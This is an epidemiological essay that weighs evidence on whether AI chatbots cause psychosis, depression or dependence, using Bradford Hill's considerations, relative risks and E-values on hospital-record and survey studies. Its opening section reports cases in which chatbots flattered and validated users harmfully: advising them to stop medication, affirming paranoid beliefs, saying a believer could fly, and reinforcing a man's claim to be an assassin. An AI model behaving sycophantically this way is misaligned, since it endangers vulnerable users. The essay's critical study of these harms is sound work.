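# Do AI chatbots harm users' mental health? The evidence judged by Bradford Hill's considerations

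## The claims of harm and Hill's nine considerations

Chatbots are products that use a large language model to hold open-ended conversations with users. A large language model is a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of its input. Companies sell some chatbots as general assistants, of which OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and others as companions, which play the role of a friend or lover for weeks or years. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, put ChatGPT alone at over 800 million weekly users, and some companion services report tens of millions, according to the October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

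In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that such lifelike conversations might worsen delusions in people prone to them. Since then journalists, clinicians and bereaved families have attributed a growing list of harms to chatbots: delusions, mania (abnormally high energy and mood, often with very little sleep), suicidal thoughts and acts, depression, loneliness, and an emotional dependence in which the user craves the chatbot's company and defers to it. But the October update lists relief of loneliness and depression among the possible benefits of companions, so people disagree about whether chatbots worsen or relieve these two alleged harms.

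Most accounts attribute the harm to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In the cases that Augustin and colleagues describe, the chatbots' output reportedly included advice to stop medication and see less of family, agreement that someone was watching the user, and in one conversation an assurance that a person who truly believed they could fly would not fall from a 19-storey building. Chatbots may also cause harm without sycophancy. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training who founded a research group on AI and mental health at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT about an ache or pain. The answer is sensible and suitably reassuring, but she asks for it 20 times a day with nobody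 there to notice, and the habit may be feeding her anxiety.

OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds OpenAI's figure of about 0.15% for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The 0.07% comes to roughly half a million people, which is a good reason to care how ChatGPT responds to them. But the count is not evidence that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, because it has no comparison group of non-users, and any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are ill for unrelated reasons. In the UK and Australia, about 2–3% of people experience psychosis at some point in their lives, commonly for the first time between the ages of 16 and 30, according to the University of Birmingham's *Psychosis patients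 ‘living in metaphor’*.

### "AI psychosis" and the four roles of a chatbot

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that usually includes delusions or hallucinations. A delusion is commonly described as a fixed or false belief. Clinicians look for a belief that the patient firmly holds despite plain evidence against it and that the people around the patient do not share. The press uses the term "AI psychosis", which many psychiatrists dislike.

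Sarma objects that the name implies a direct cause, which nobody has established, and prefers "AI-associated psychosis". John Torous treats psychosis and directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In the Harvard interview *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, he says that the term is a media label, not a diagnosis, and that people now apply it whenever AI is involved at all. He argues that if chatbots really do induce psychosis in a few people, this broad use makes those cases hard to identify. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes the phenomenon as a familiar illness in a modern form, but adds that an interactive system makes collusion with the illness easier. Hudon and Stip keep the term, but as a framework for considering how prolonged engagement with a chatbot might trigger, amplify or reshape psychotic experience in vulnerable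 people.

The second half of the label is doubtful too. Augustin and colleagues note that nobody has established whether previously healthy users who develop these beliefs also have the disordered thinking typical of schizophrenia. They prefer the term "AI-associated delusions", which they define as persistent false beliefs that user and chatbot build up together through sustained interaction. That definition is a poor fit for studying cause because it assumes the chatbot contributes. A neutral definition would be delusions that arise or worsen during chatbot use, whatever the cause.

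Even with a neutral name, the cases allege different things. *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (Flathers, Roux and Torous, 2026) is a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health* by a software engineer, a person who has lived with schizophrenia and a psychiatrist. It sorts the cases by the chatbot's role. The chatbot is a catalyst when it brings on new symptoms in someone previously healthy, and an amplifier when it worsens existing symptoms. It is a coauthor when it helps develop a harmful narrative, and an object when it is only what the delusion is about.

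Each role implies a different claim about what would have happened without the chatbot. In one of the cases behind the typology, a father asked a chatbot about the number pi, went on to talk with it for more than 300 hours, and developed a delusion about formulas that could alter reality. Calling the chatbot a catalyst in this case means claiming that he would have stayed well without it, or at least stayed well for longer. This is the most serious of the claims and the hardest to prove from press reports, which often omit details such as a family history of schizophrenia. Torous thinks such cases are very rare. The headlines had led him to expect a wave of patients in his clinic, but it never came. Sarma also thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he adds that nobody knows for sure.

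The amplifier claim is more modest. It holds that without the chatbot, an existing illness would have been milder or stayed without symptoms for longer. Torous imagines a patient who manages a diagnosed illness well, then begins a make-believe romance with a chatbot that lasts through the night. The patient sleeps less and withdraws from other people. To test this claim, a researcher has to compare people who are already ill with one another, not with healthy people.

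A chatbot that acts as coauthor of a person's belief may do great damage without affecting the onset or severity of an illness, because it changes the content of the belief and what the person does about it. In 2021 a young man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the queen. Court records showed that his chatbot companion had reinforced his statement that he was an assassin. He might have been unwell without the chatbot, but the question is whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

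If the chatbot is only the object of a delusion, the causal claim fails. A person who is developing schizophrenia may come to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, as others have believed that the television was speaking to them, and Torous expects the illness to continue without the chatbot. Augustin and colleagues suspect that delusions *about* a technology, as with radio and television, are giving way to delusions built through conversation *with* it. They offer this as a working hypothesis and leave open whether the mechanism is new or a stronger form of an old one.

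The typology is useful, but its four classes can overlap because they rest on two different distinctions. Catalyst and amplifier differ in the person's earlier health, while coauthor and object differ in the chatbot's part in the belief. One of the motivating cases, an Australian woman whose early psychotic symptoms worsened when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs, seems to fit both amplifier and coauthor. Telling catalyst from amplifier also requires knowing when the illness began, and psychotic illness often begins with months of vague changes that nobody recognises at the time. Sarma adds that heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, a possibility for which the typology has no separate class. He has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and do not cause it.

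### What it means to call a chatbot a cause

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a particular case of disease as an earlier event, condition or characteristic that was necessary for the disease to occur when it did, given that other conditions were fixed. Without the cause, the disease would have occurred later or not at all. This definition is counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

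A cause in this sense need not be enough on its own. Rothman and Greenland observe that people think of a light switch as the cause of the light, though it does nothing without current, wiring and a working bulb. Rothman and Greenland call a minimal set of conditions that makes the disease inevitable a sufficient cause, and each member of the set a component cause. An inherited liability, a bereavement, a week of bad sleep and forty hours of conversation with an agreeable chatbot could all be component causes of one delusional episode, so the inherited liability would not prove that the chatbot had no effect.

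That does not follow. In their hypothetical example, the yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 1 in those who neither smoke nor drink, 4 in those who only smoke, 3 in those who only drink and 12 in those who do both. Without smoking, the last group's rate would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of its cases. Without drinking, the rate would fall to 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases need both. Similarly, a family history of psychosis and a chatbot can both be causes of the same episode.

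For one person, the effect of using a chatbot is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the person's outcome with the chatbot and Y(0) is the outcome of the same person, over the same period, without it. Nobody ever observes both, which is one reason why it can be easier to learn whether chatbots cause a harm at all than whether one of them harmed a given user. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, explain the usual way round the difficulty: investigators compare a group of exposed people with a group of unexposed people. The comparison is sound if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that the unexposed would have had the same risk as the exposed if they had been exposed as well. Otherwise the difference between users and non-users is a sum of two things:

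*observed difference in risk = effect of use on the users + difference in risk that would have existed anyway*

A good deal of the dispute over chatbots and mental health is about the size of the last term.

Confounding can produce an association between chatbot use and depression even if neither causes the other. A confounder is a third factor that influences both the exposure and the outcome, as isolation might here. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on depression and, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a town of 5,000 are isolated. Half of the isolated people use a chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of everyone else, and 20% of the isolated people are depressed, compared with 5% of everyone else. The town then has 900 heavy users, of whom 120 are depressed, and 4,100 other people, of whom 280 are depressed. Heavy users have nearly twice the risk of depression, 13.3% against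 6.8%, because more of them are isolated.

How an analyst should treat lack of sleep depends on whether it began before the chatbot use. If a person who already cannot sleep turns to a chatbot and later becomes manic, the insomnia may be a confounder, and the analyst should adjust for it. If the conversation keeps the person awake, the lost sleep is a mediator, a step by which the chatbot leads to mania, and adjusting for it would hide part of the chatbot's effect. Torous remarks that people in the apparent catalyst cases have often been staying up all night and isolating themselves, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. That behaviour could be an alternative explanation for the psychosis or part of the chatbot's effect, depending on which came first.

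In reverse causation, the outcome or its early stage causes the exposure. Sarma's patient with the showers is the simplest example. Some evidence also bears more directly on chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often ask search engines about their delusional perceptions, and chatbots are now replacing search engines. A record of long, strange conversations just before a hospital admission would be expected whether the chatbot caused the illness or the illness led the patient to use the chatbot.

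Selection bias comes from the way people enter a study. Journalists choose cases because a chatbot features in them, so every case in a press collection will involve one, whatever effect chatbots have on people in general. Selection bias can also make chatbots look safer than they are. A survey that recruits from a forum of devoted companion chatbot users will miss people who felt worse and deleted the app.

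A related problem is detection bias, in which the exposure makes a doctor more likely to find or record the disease. Rothman and Greenland give the example of women who took oestrogen after the menopause and had far more diagnosed cancer of the womb lining. Two critics proposed that oestrogen merely caused bleeding, which sent the women to a doctor, who found cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for a while. Comparing short-term and long-term users settled the question, because the two explanations implied different patterns. If the critics were right, the excess should have been greatest in women who had taken oestrogen only briefly, since the bleeding tends to start early. If oestrogen caused the cancer, risk should have grown with longer use. Among recent users, the association was as strong in long-term as in short-term users, so detection bias could explain at most a small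 part of it. Detection bias may also affect the evidence on chatbots, because a psychiatrist who has read about AI psychosis will ask about chatbots and record the answer, whereas a few years ago nobody would have asked.

### Hill's address of 1965

Austin Bradford Hill addressed these difficulties on 14 January 1965, at the first meeting of the Section of Occupational Medicine of the Royal Society of Medicine. Hill was an English medical statistician who, with Richard Doll, had done much to show that smoking causes lung cancer. He took his examples largely from the workplace. He asked, for instance, when a physician who notices that a respiratory illness is associated with a dust in the air can conclude that the dust causes the illness.

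Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, declined to discuss the meaning of "cause". He held that the decisive question for preventive medicine is whether changing the environmental feature would change how often the illness occurs. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, takes this to mean that Hill had the counterfactual idea in mind without spelling it out.

Hill's nine considerations apply only after observations have shown an association between two variables that is clear-cut and larger than one would care to attribute to chance. A series of case reports about chatbot users, however striking, does not yet show such an association, because it includes no rate of illness among non-users for comparison.

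| Consideration | What one looks for | Hill's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | A high risk among the exposed relative to the unexposed | Chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer at some 200 times the rate of workers without special exposure to tar or mineral oils |
| Consistency | The same association in different hands, places and times | 29 retrospective and 7 prospective inquiries linked smoking with lung cancer |
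| Specificity | An excess confined to certain people and certain diseases | Nickel refiners in South Wales had an excess of cancers of the lung and nose, and of no other cause of death |
| Temporality | Exposure before illness | Does a diet lead to a disease, or does the early disease lead to the diet? |
| Biological gradient | More illness with more exposure | Yearly lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors rose from 0.07 in non-smokers to 2.27 in those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day |
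| Plausibility | A mechanism that present knowledge allows | A 19th-century essayist found it absurd to blame typhus on a ship's vermin |
| Coherence | No serious conflict with the known facts of the disease | Lung cancer had increased over the same generation as cigarette smoking |
| Experiment | A fall in illness after someone removes the exposure | Employers reduce the dust or change the oil; people stop smoking |
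| Analogy | A similar cause already known to have a similar effect | After thalidomide and rubella, slighter evidence would do against another drug or virus in pregnancy |

Hill qualified nearly all nine considerations. A weak association may still be causal. For example, few people who carry the meningococcus develop the meningitis it causes. A cause may also have many effects, and milk once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid. Plausibility depends on the knowledge of the day. An essayist once dismissed the idea that vermin spread typhus as absurd, but it was correct.

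On consistency, Hill repeated a colleague's warning that applies to much research on chatbots. Suppose investigators ask patients awaiting surgery for a peptic ulcer about recent domestic crises, and compare them with hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital at once if his ulcer perforates, but he may put off going for a hernia. Crises will therefore look like a cause of ulcers even if they aren't, and repeating the study will give the same misleading result. Hill put more weight on similar results from quite different methods.

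Hill's best example against rigid rules was the nickel refinery. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, sixteen died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one expected from national rates, and eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with less than one expected. The refinery had changed its process in 1923, and no man who started work there after that year developed cancer of the nose. Hill accepted the hazard as proven even though nobody had repeated the observation elsewhere or identified the agent, and no animal experiment had supported it until shortly before his lecture.

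Hill concluded that none of the nine considerations can bring indisputable evidence for or against a cause, and that none "can be required as a sine qua non". They help to answer one underlying question, whether there is "any other way of explaining the set of facts before us". Formal tests of statistical significance cannot answer it, because they guard against chance but not against a sample that is unlike the population. Hill also complained that people far too often read "no significant difference" as "no difference", which is an easy mistake to repeat with small trials of chatbots.

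Hill ended by discussing when to act on evidence. He held that evidence should be judged on its merits, but that the amount needed before intervening depends on the consequences of being wrong. Relatively slight evidence would justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence would justify replacing a suspect oil in a factory. Only very strong evidence would justify making people give up cigarettes or the fats and sugar they enjoy. By the same reasoning, a company might change a chatbot's default behaviour on evidence too weak to justify taking AI companions away from people who value them.

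### Later readings of the nine considerations

Later writers came to call Hill's considerations "the Bradford Hill criteria". Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that teachers present them as a checklist without giving a method for deciding whether each item is met, let alone for combining the results. Lucas and McMichael, in *Association or causation*, prefer to call them an "aid to thought", a description given by one of Hill's closest colleagues.

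One of the nine considerations, temporality, does look like a requirement, because an effect cannot come before its cause. Aronson (2018), in *When I use a word . . . Austin Bradford Hill’s viewpoints*, prefers to call the considerations guidelines but allows that only one is truly a criterion, presumably this one. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, a recent application of the list, attributes the exception to Hill himself by inserting the words "except temporality" into his sentence about what one may require. Hill made no such exception. His position is defensible as a claim about evidence rather than logic, since an investigator may be unable to show that the cause came first even when it did.

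Kenneth Rothman has been the most persistent critic of Hill's considerations. A summary of his objections, Columbia University's *Problems with using criteria for casual inference*, lists a problem with every item: a cause can have many effects, an exposure with a threshold need not show a gradient, and plausibility is too subjective. The most serious objection is to strength. A component cause produces an effect only in combination with other causes, so its apparent strength depends on how common those other causes are. The same chatbot could show a large effect in a population with many sleepless and isolated people and almost none in another, even if the mechanism were the same in both. Rothman and Greenland conclude that epidemiologists should measure the size of an effect and its likely errors instead of using a checklist to decide whether the effect exists. This is sound advice when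 there are enough data to measure an effect. When the evidence consists of case reports, small trials and tests on simulated users, someone still has to judge what it shows as a whole, and Hill wrote his considerations for that situation.

*The evolution of evidence hierarchies* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2009) kept most of Hill's thinking but regrouped it into three categories: direct evidence that the exposure changes the outcome, mechanistic evidence about how it could, and parallel evidence from related studies. For chatbots, this grouping prevents a common confusion between mechanistic and direct evidence. An experiment in which a model endorses a simulated patient's delusions is mechanistic evidence. Repeating it would make the mechanism more certain but would not show that any user had become ill.

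Shimonovich and colleagues compare Hill's nine considerations with three newer tools. The first is causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, so that confounders and mediators are visible. The second is Rothman's model of component causes. The third is GRADE, the most widely used system for rating a body of medical evidence. In GRADE, randomised trials start at high certainty and other studies at low, and the ratings then move up or down. A relative risk of 2 to 5 counts as large. The association in the invented town above, which isolation fully explained, falls just short of that.

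In this comparison, the newer tools support strength, temporality, plausibility and experiment, but give little support to coherence and analogy. Agreement between studies is weaker evidence than Hill's readers tend to suppose, because the studies may share a bias, and unexplained disagreement is more informative. A confounder can easily produce a gradient. If lonelier people use chatbots for longer, more use will go with more distress whether or not use does any harm. In place of specificity, Shimonovich and colleagues recommend negative controls, which are exposures or outcomes that should show no association if the causal claim is right. In their example, a researcher who suspects that alcohol promotes tuberculosis checks whether drinkers also have more head lice. Alcohol does not cause lice, but overcrowding spreads them, so an excess of lice would mean that the adjustment for overcrowding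 had failed.

Another criticism, made in *Causality analysis of toxicological mechanisms in networked systems*, is that Hill's list suits a single agent with a linear effect better than a network with feedback. A conversation with a chatbot involves feedback because the user's message shapes the reply and the reply shapes the user's next message, whereas factory dust does not change in response to the worker who breathes it.

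In February 2026, a report by Bengio and colleagues found that systematic studies were lacking and that there was "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue". The report drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. But it also cited research in which chatbots encouraged delusional thinking, and it found studies of AI companions divided. Some associated heavy use with more loneliness, while others found less loneliness or no measurable effect. The report also noted that people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more heavily and may be more susceptible to having their symptoms amplified. Amplified symptoms would be a real harm, but heavier use by vulnerable people would make chatbots look harmful even if they were not. Either would raise the rate of illness among heavy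 users, so that rate alone cannot show whether chatbots cause harm.

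## Strength of the association

The size of the excess among heavy users gives some help in choosing between these explanations, because a large excess is harder to blame on the kind of people who use chatbots. Epidemiologists usually express it as a relative risk:

*relative risk = risk among the exposed ÷ risk among the unexposed*

A relative risk of 1 means that the two groups have the same risk, and a relative risk of 2 means that the exposed group has twice the risk. In Hill's figures for lung cancer deaths among doctors, the heaviest smokers had a relative risk of about 32 compared with non-smokers. Hill argued that any other explanation for lung cancer in smokers would require a feature of life tied so closely to smoking that it "should be easily detectable" (quoted by Shimonovich and colleagues).

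The number of people an exposure harms depends on how common the illness is as well as on the relative risk. If 27 people in 100,000 develop an illness each year, doubling the risk adds 27 cases per 100,000. If a quarter of adults have symptoms of depression, raising the risk by a tenth adds 2,500. A weak association with depression could therefore mean many more cases than a strong one with psychosis.

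### Cornfield's condition and the E-value

In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues turned the intuition about large excesses into algebra. Some critics held that a hidden trait, perhaps an inherited one, made people both smoke and develop lung cancer. Suppose they were right and smoking did nothing. Let a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the trait, and let the trait multiply the risk of cancer by k. Then:

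*observed relative risk = (1 + p₁(k − 1)) ÷ (1 + p₀(k − 1))*

This ratio cannot exceed p₁ ÷ p₀, however large k is. It also cannot exceed k, even if every smoker has the trait and no non-smoker does. To produce a ninefold excess of lung cancer, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and also multiply the risk by at least nine, but nobody could identify such a trait.

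Schield quotes a commentary criticizing people who have since reversed the argument and dismissed any relative risk below about 3. Cornfield's algebra does not support that. A weak association is easier to explain by confounding, but someone still has to identify the confounder.

Cornfield's two conditions are also too lenient on the confounder, as Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, showed. Their result covers any number of confounders of any kind. Let *a* be the strength of the association between exposure and confounder, and *b* the strength of the association between confounder and outcome, both as relative risks. Without any causal effect, the largest relative risk the confounder can produce is:

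*ab ÷ (a + b − 1)*

A confounder with *a* = *b* = 2 just meets Cornfield's conditions for explaining a relative risk of 2, but the formula shows that it can produce at most 1.33. To find out how strong it would have to be, set *a* equal to *b* and solve for the observed relative risk, RR. The answer is now known as the E-value:

*E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))*

For a relative risk of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or 3.41. A confounder could explain the whole association only if its link to the exposure or its link to the outcome had a strength of 3.41 or more. The other link could be weaker, but not below 2. For example, a confounder ten times as common among the exposed would need to multiply the risk of the outcome by only 2.25. For the ninefold excess in smokers, the E-value is about 17.5.

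In the previous section's invented town, isolation was about 4.6 times as common among heavy chatbot users as among everyone else, and it multiplied the risk of depression by 4. According to the formula, a confounder that strong can produce a relative risk of up to 2.4. In the town it produced 1.95, which is within that limit.

An E-value addresses only confounding. A high E-value does not rule out that early illness leads people to use chatbots, or that a survey attracts an unusual set of users. An E-value is also hard to interpret without some idea of how strong the likely confounders are, and researchers have few measurements of that for chatbot use.

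### Psychosis: counts without a comparison

Nobody can yet calculate an E-value for chatbots and psychosis, because nobody has estimated the relative risk. That estimate requires counts of people who did and did not become ill, among both users and non-users. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as media accounts, case reports, conceptual papers and early clinical data. The clinical data so far cover only some of the users who became ill.

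The most detailed count comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Clinicians there checked the hospital's records after noticing more patients arriving with delusions involving AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched mental health patients' notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 for words related to AI. After they excluded accidental matches and patients without a diagnosed psychotic disorder, 73 of the 215,712 patients remained.

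Two raters then sorted the 73 into three groups. "AI psychosis" meant that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis. "AI-related psychotic content" meant that AI featured in a delusion but the notes mentioned no chatbot use. The neutral group had used a chatbot for something ordinary, such as finding recipes.

| Group | Patients | Median age | In a first psychotic episode | Earlier psychiatric admission |
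|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 27.5 | 17 (61%) | 16 (57%) |
| AI-related psychotic content | 28 | 36.5 | 8 (29%) | 22 (79%) |
| Neutral use | 17 | 29 | 3 (18%) | 14 (82%) |

The main finding is that patients were more often newly ill when their notes described harmful chatbot use (61% versus 29%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.03). All 73 patients had a psychotic disorder, so the comparison cannot show whether chatbot users are more likely to develop one, and the ratio of about 2 is not a relative risk.

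There are several possible reasons for that. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot's replies. Bergson and colleagues counted a case as a first episode if the treatment team recorded the AI interaction during the patient's first psychiatric presentation for psychotic symptoms. Notes from a first presentation may also be more likely to mention AI use, because clinicians probably ask a new patient many more questions than someone they have treated for ten years. Of the 28 first-episode patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so the episode was seldom their first contact with psychiatry.

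The raters also assigned each of the 28 cases to one of the four roles in Flathers, Roux and Torous's typology. They judged the chatbot an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a coauthor in none, and one case fitted no role. Only three patients in more than three years therefore support the most serious claim, that a chatbot brought on psychosis in a previously healthy person. The six "object" ratings seem inconsistent with the raters' earlier judgment that chatbot use made the illness worse in all 28 cases, because in that role the chatbot is only what the delusion is about. The absence of coauthors may mean little, since clinicians' notes rarely record a conversation in enough detail to show user and chatbot building a belief together.

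A keyword search misses an unknown number of cases because it finds only what a clinician asked about or a patient volunteered, and someone then wrote down. The ratings, however, could count too many cases. Nobody has clinically validated them, and the definition of AI psychosis already includes the causal judgement that the study should test. The raters agreed on 86% of the group assignments and 83% of the roles, which is reasonable, but their agreement could reflect a shared assumption. At least one of them also helped to decide which patients were in a first episode. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their way of finding cases was biased and that they studied a single site. Although 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, they say that their design cannot establish causation.

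Bergson and colleagues are less careful with their headline rate. The 28 patients make up 0.013% of those in mental health care, which they say converges with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. But the first figure is a share of psychiatric patients over 40 months, the second is a share of ChatGPT's users in one week, and the third is a share of messages. There is no reason to expect them to match, and a match would not support any of them.

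Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard had already done a similar search with a wider definition of harm. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings in more than 10 million notes on 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two assessors judged that the notes on 38 of these patients were compatible with harm, including 11 with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

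The notes record chatbot use by 126 patients, or 0.23% of a group with a median age of 27. The true share of users must have been many times higher, since ChatGPT became one of the most widely used products in the world during those years. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, and with so little recorded use he may well be right. But harmless use also went unrecorded, and it was likely more common than unrecorded harmful use. Østergaard also attributes some of the rise in such notes over time to growing awareness among staff. He and his colleagues state that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot.

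OpenAI can see the conversations themselves, so its count does not depend on what clinicians record. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the source of the 0.07% estimate for signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

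These numbers are sensitive to false alarms. OpenAI says in a footnote to its post that it has to accept some in order to catch a useful share of rare conversations. As an invented example, if 2 in 10,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system flagged all of them plus another 5 in 10,000 by mistake, it would flag 0.07% of users, most of them wrongly.

A fairly simple study could supply the comparison with non-users that all these counts lack. Researchers could ask every patient with a first episode of psychosis about chatbot use in the months before it began, and ask healthy people of the same age, sex and area the same questions. If half the patients and a third of the others had been heavy users, the odds of heavy use would be twice as high among the patients. Because psychosis is rare, that ratio would be close to the relative risk. Even the background level of use is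 uncertain. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German psychotherapy clinic, cites general surveys in which 25% to 50% of respondents turned to chatbots for their mental health, but notes that estimates for clinical populations are largely absent.

### How many cases coincidence would produce

Without a comparison group, one can at least ask how many chatbot users would become psychotic if chatbots had no effect at all. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, reviewed 177 studies and arrived at a pooled rate of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7. Suppose a chatbot has 900 million weekly users, somewhat more than Altman claimed for ChatGPT in October 2025:

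*900,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 240,000 first episodes a year*

That is about 4,600 a week. With 800 million users the yearly figure would be about 213,000.

Many of these people would also have been heavy chatbot users. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found that about a fifth of those who used AI at least weekly used it several times a day. If the same were true of the 900 million, and heavy use were unrelated to psychosis, nearly 49,000 people who use a chatbot several times a day would have a first episode each year. Journalists and clinicians could collect hundreds of such cases even if chatbots caused none of them.

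The calculation assumes that the 900 million are the same people all year and that they have the average risk of the populations in the review. Both assumptions are rough. The pooled rate applies to ages 18 to 64, but some chatbot users are younger or older. Users are younger on average than the general population, and young adults have a higher risk of psychosis, so the estimate is probably too low in this respect. It could also be too high or too low because 79% of the studies took place in Europe and rates varied greatly from place to place. The figure also excludes relapses in people who were already ill, although the raters at Vanderbilt thought worsening of existing symptoms was far more common than new illness.

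This many coincidental cases could also hide a real effect. If chatbots raised the risk of a first episode by a tenth, they would cause about 24,000 extra cases a year among the 900 million users. Psychiatrists would find it very hard to tell these cases from the other 240,000, and no clinic would see enough of them to notice a change.

### Depression and signs of psychosis risk in surveys

For more common outcomes, surveys compare heavy users with other people. In April and May 2025, Perlis and colleagues surveyed adults in all 50 US states from a volunteer online panel. Participants reported how often they used AI and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on depressive symptoms scored from 0 to 27, where 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. Among the 10.3% who used AI at least daily, 32.0% scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of the rest.

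Perlis and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46) after adjusting for age, gender, education, income, race and type of area. Among people aged 45 to 64, the odds ratio was 1.54. Adding social media use to the analysis of symptom scores made no difference. The average differences in those scores were small. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than those who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher.

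An odds ratio is not quite a relative risk. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and when an outcome is common, a ratio of odds is further from 1 than the ratio of risks. The raw percentages in the survey give a relative risk of 1.24 but an odds ratio of 1.35. For outcomes that affect at least 15% of people, the *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio before computing an E-value. The square root of 1.29 is about 1.14, so:

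*E-value = 1.14 + √(1.14 × 0.14) ≈ 1.5*

The raw relative risk of 1.24 gives an E-value of about 1.8. Both are low. Perlis and colleagues say they could not exclude confounding by existing psychiatric diagnoses. Suppose past depression makes present depression five times as likely. By Ding and VanderWeele's formula, past depression could then explain the adjusted association if it were only about 1.2 times as common among daily users as among other people. A difference of that size would not be surprising. Perlis and colleagues also say their results are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more.

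The weak average association does not rule out a strong effect on a few people. If chatbots multiplied the risk of depression tenfold, but only in a group that would otherwise account for 2% of cases, the relative risk for users as a whole would be 0.98 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, close to the estimates from the survey. A slight effect on everyone, or benefit to some users and harm to others, could produce the same number.

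In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) found a larger ratio when they asked about early signs of psychosis. In July 2025, they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 952 responses. A screening questionnaire placed 28% of these people at elevated risk, but it picks up something much more common than psychotic illness. A high score means that a clinician should look further.

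People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI. But among those who had tried it, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group (odds ratio 2.56). Of the 113 people who used AI several times a day, 53 (47%) were at elevated risk, compared with 188 (26%) of the other 732 who had tried it. This gives a relative risk of 1.83 and an E-value of about 3.1.

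That E-value is fairly high, but it has to account for more confounding than it would in the survey by Perlis and colleagues, because Buck and Maheux did not adjust this ratio for anything. Loneliness, unemployment, poor sleep and other differences between the groups can all contribute. The E-value also can't establish the direction of the effect. People at elevated risk were more likely to regard AI as a therapist (46.5% against 22.0%), which would make sense if distress had led them to use it.

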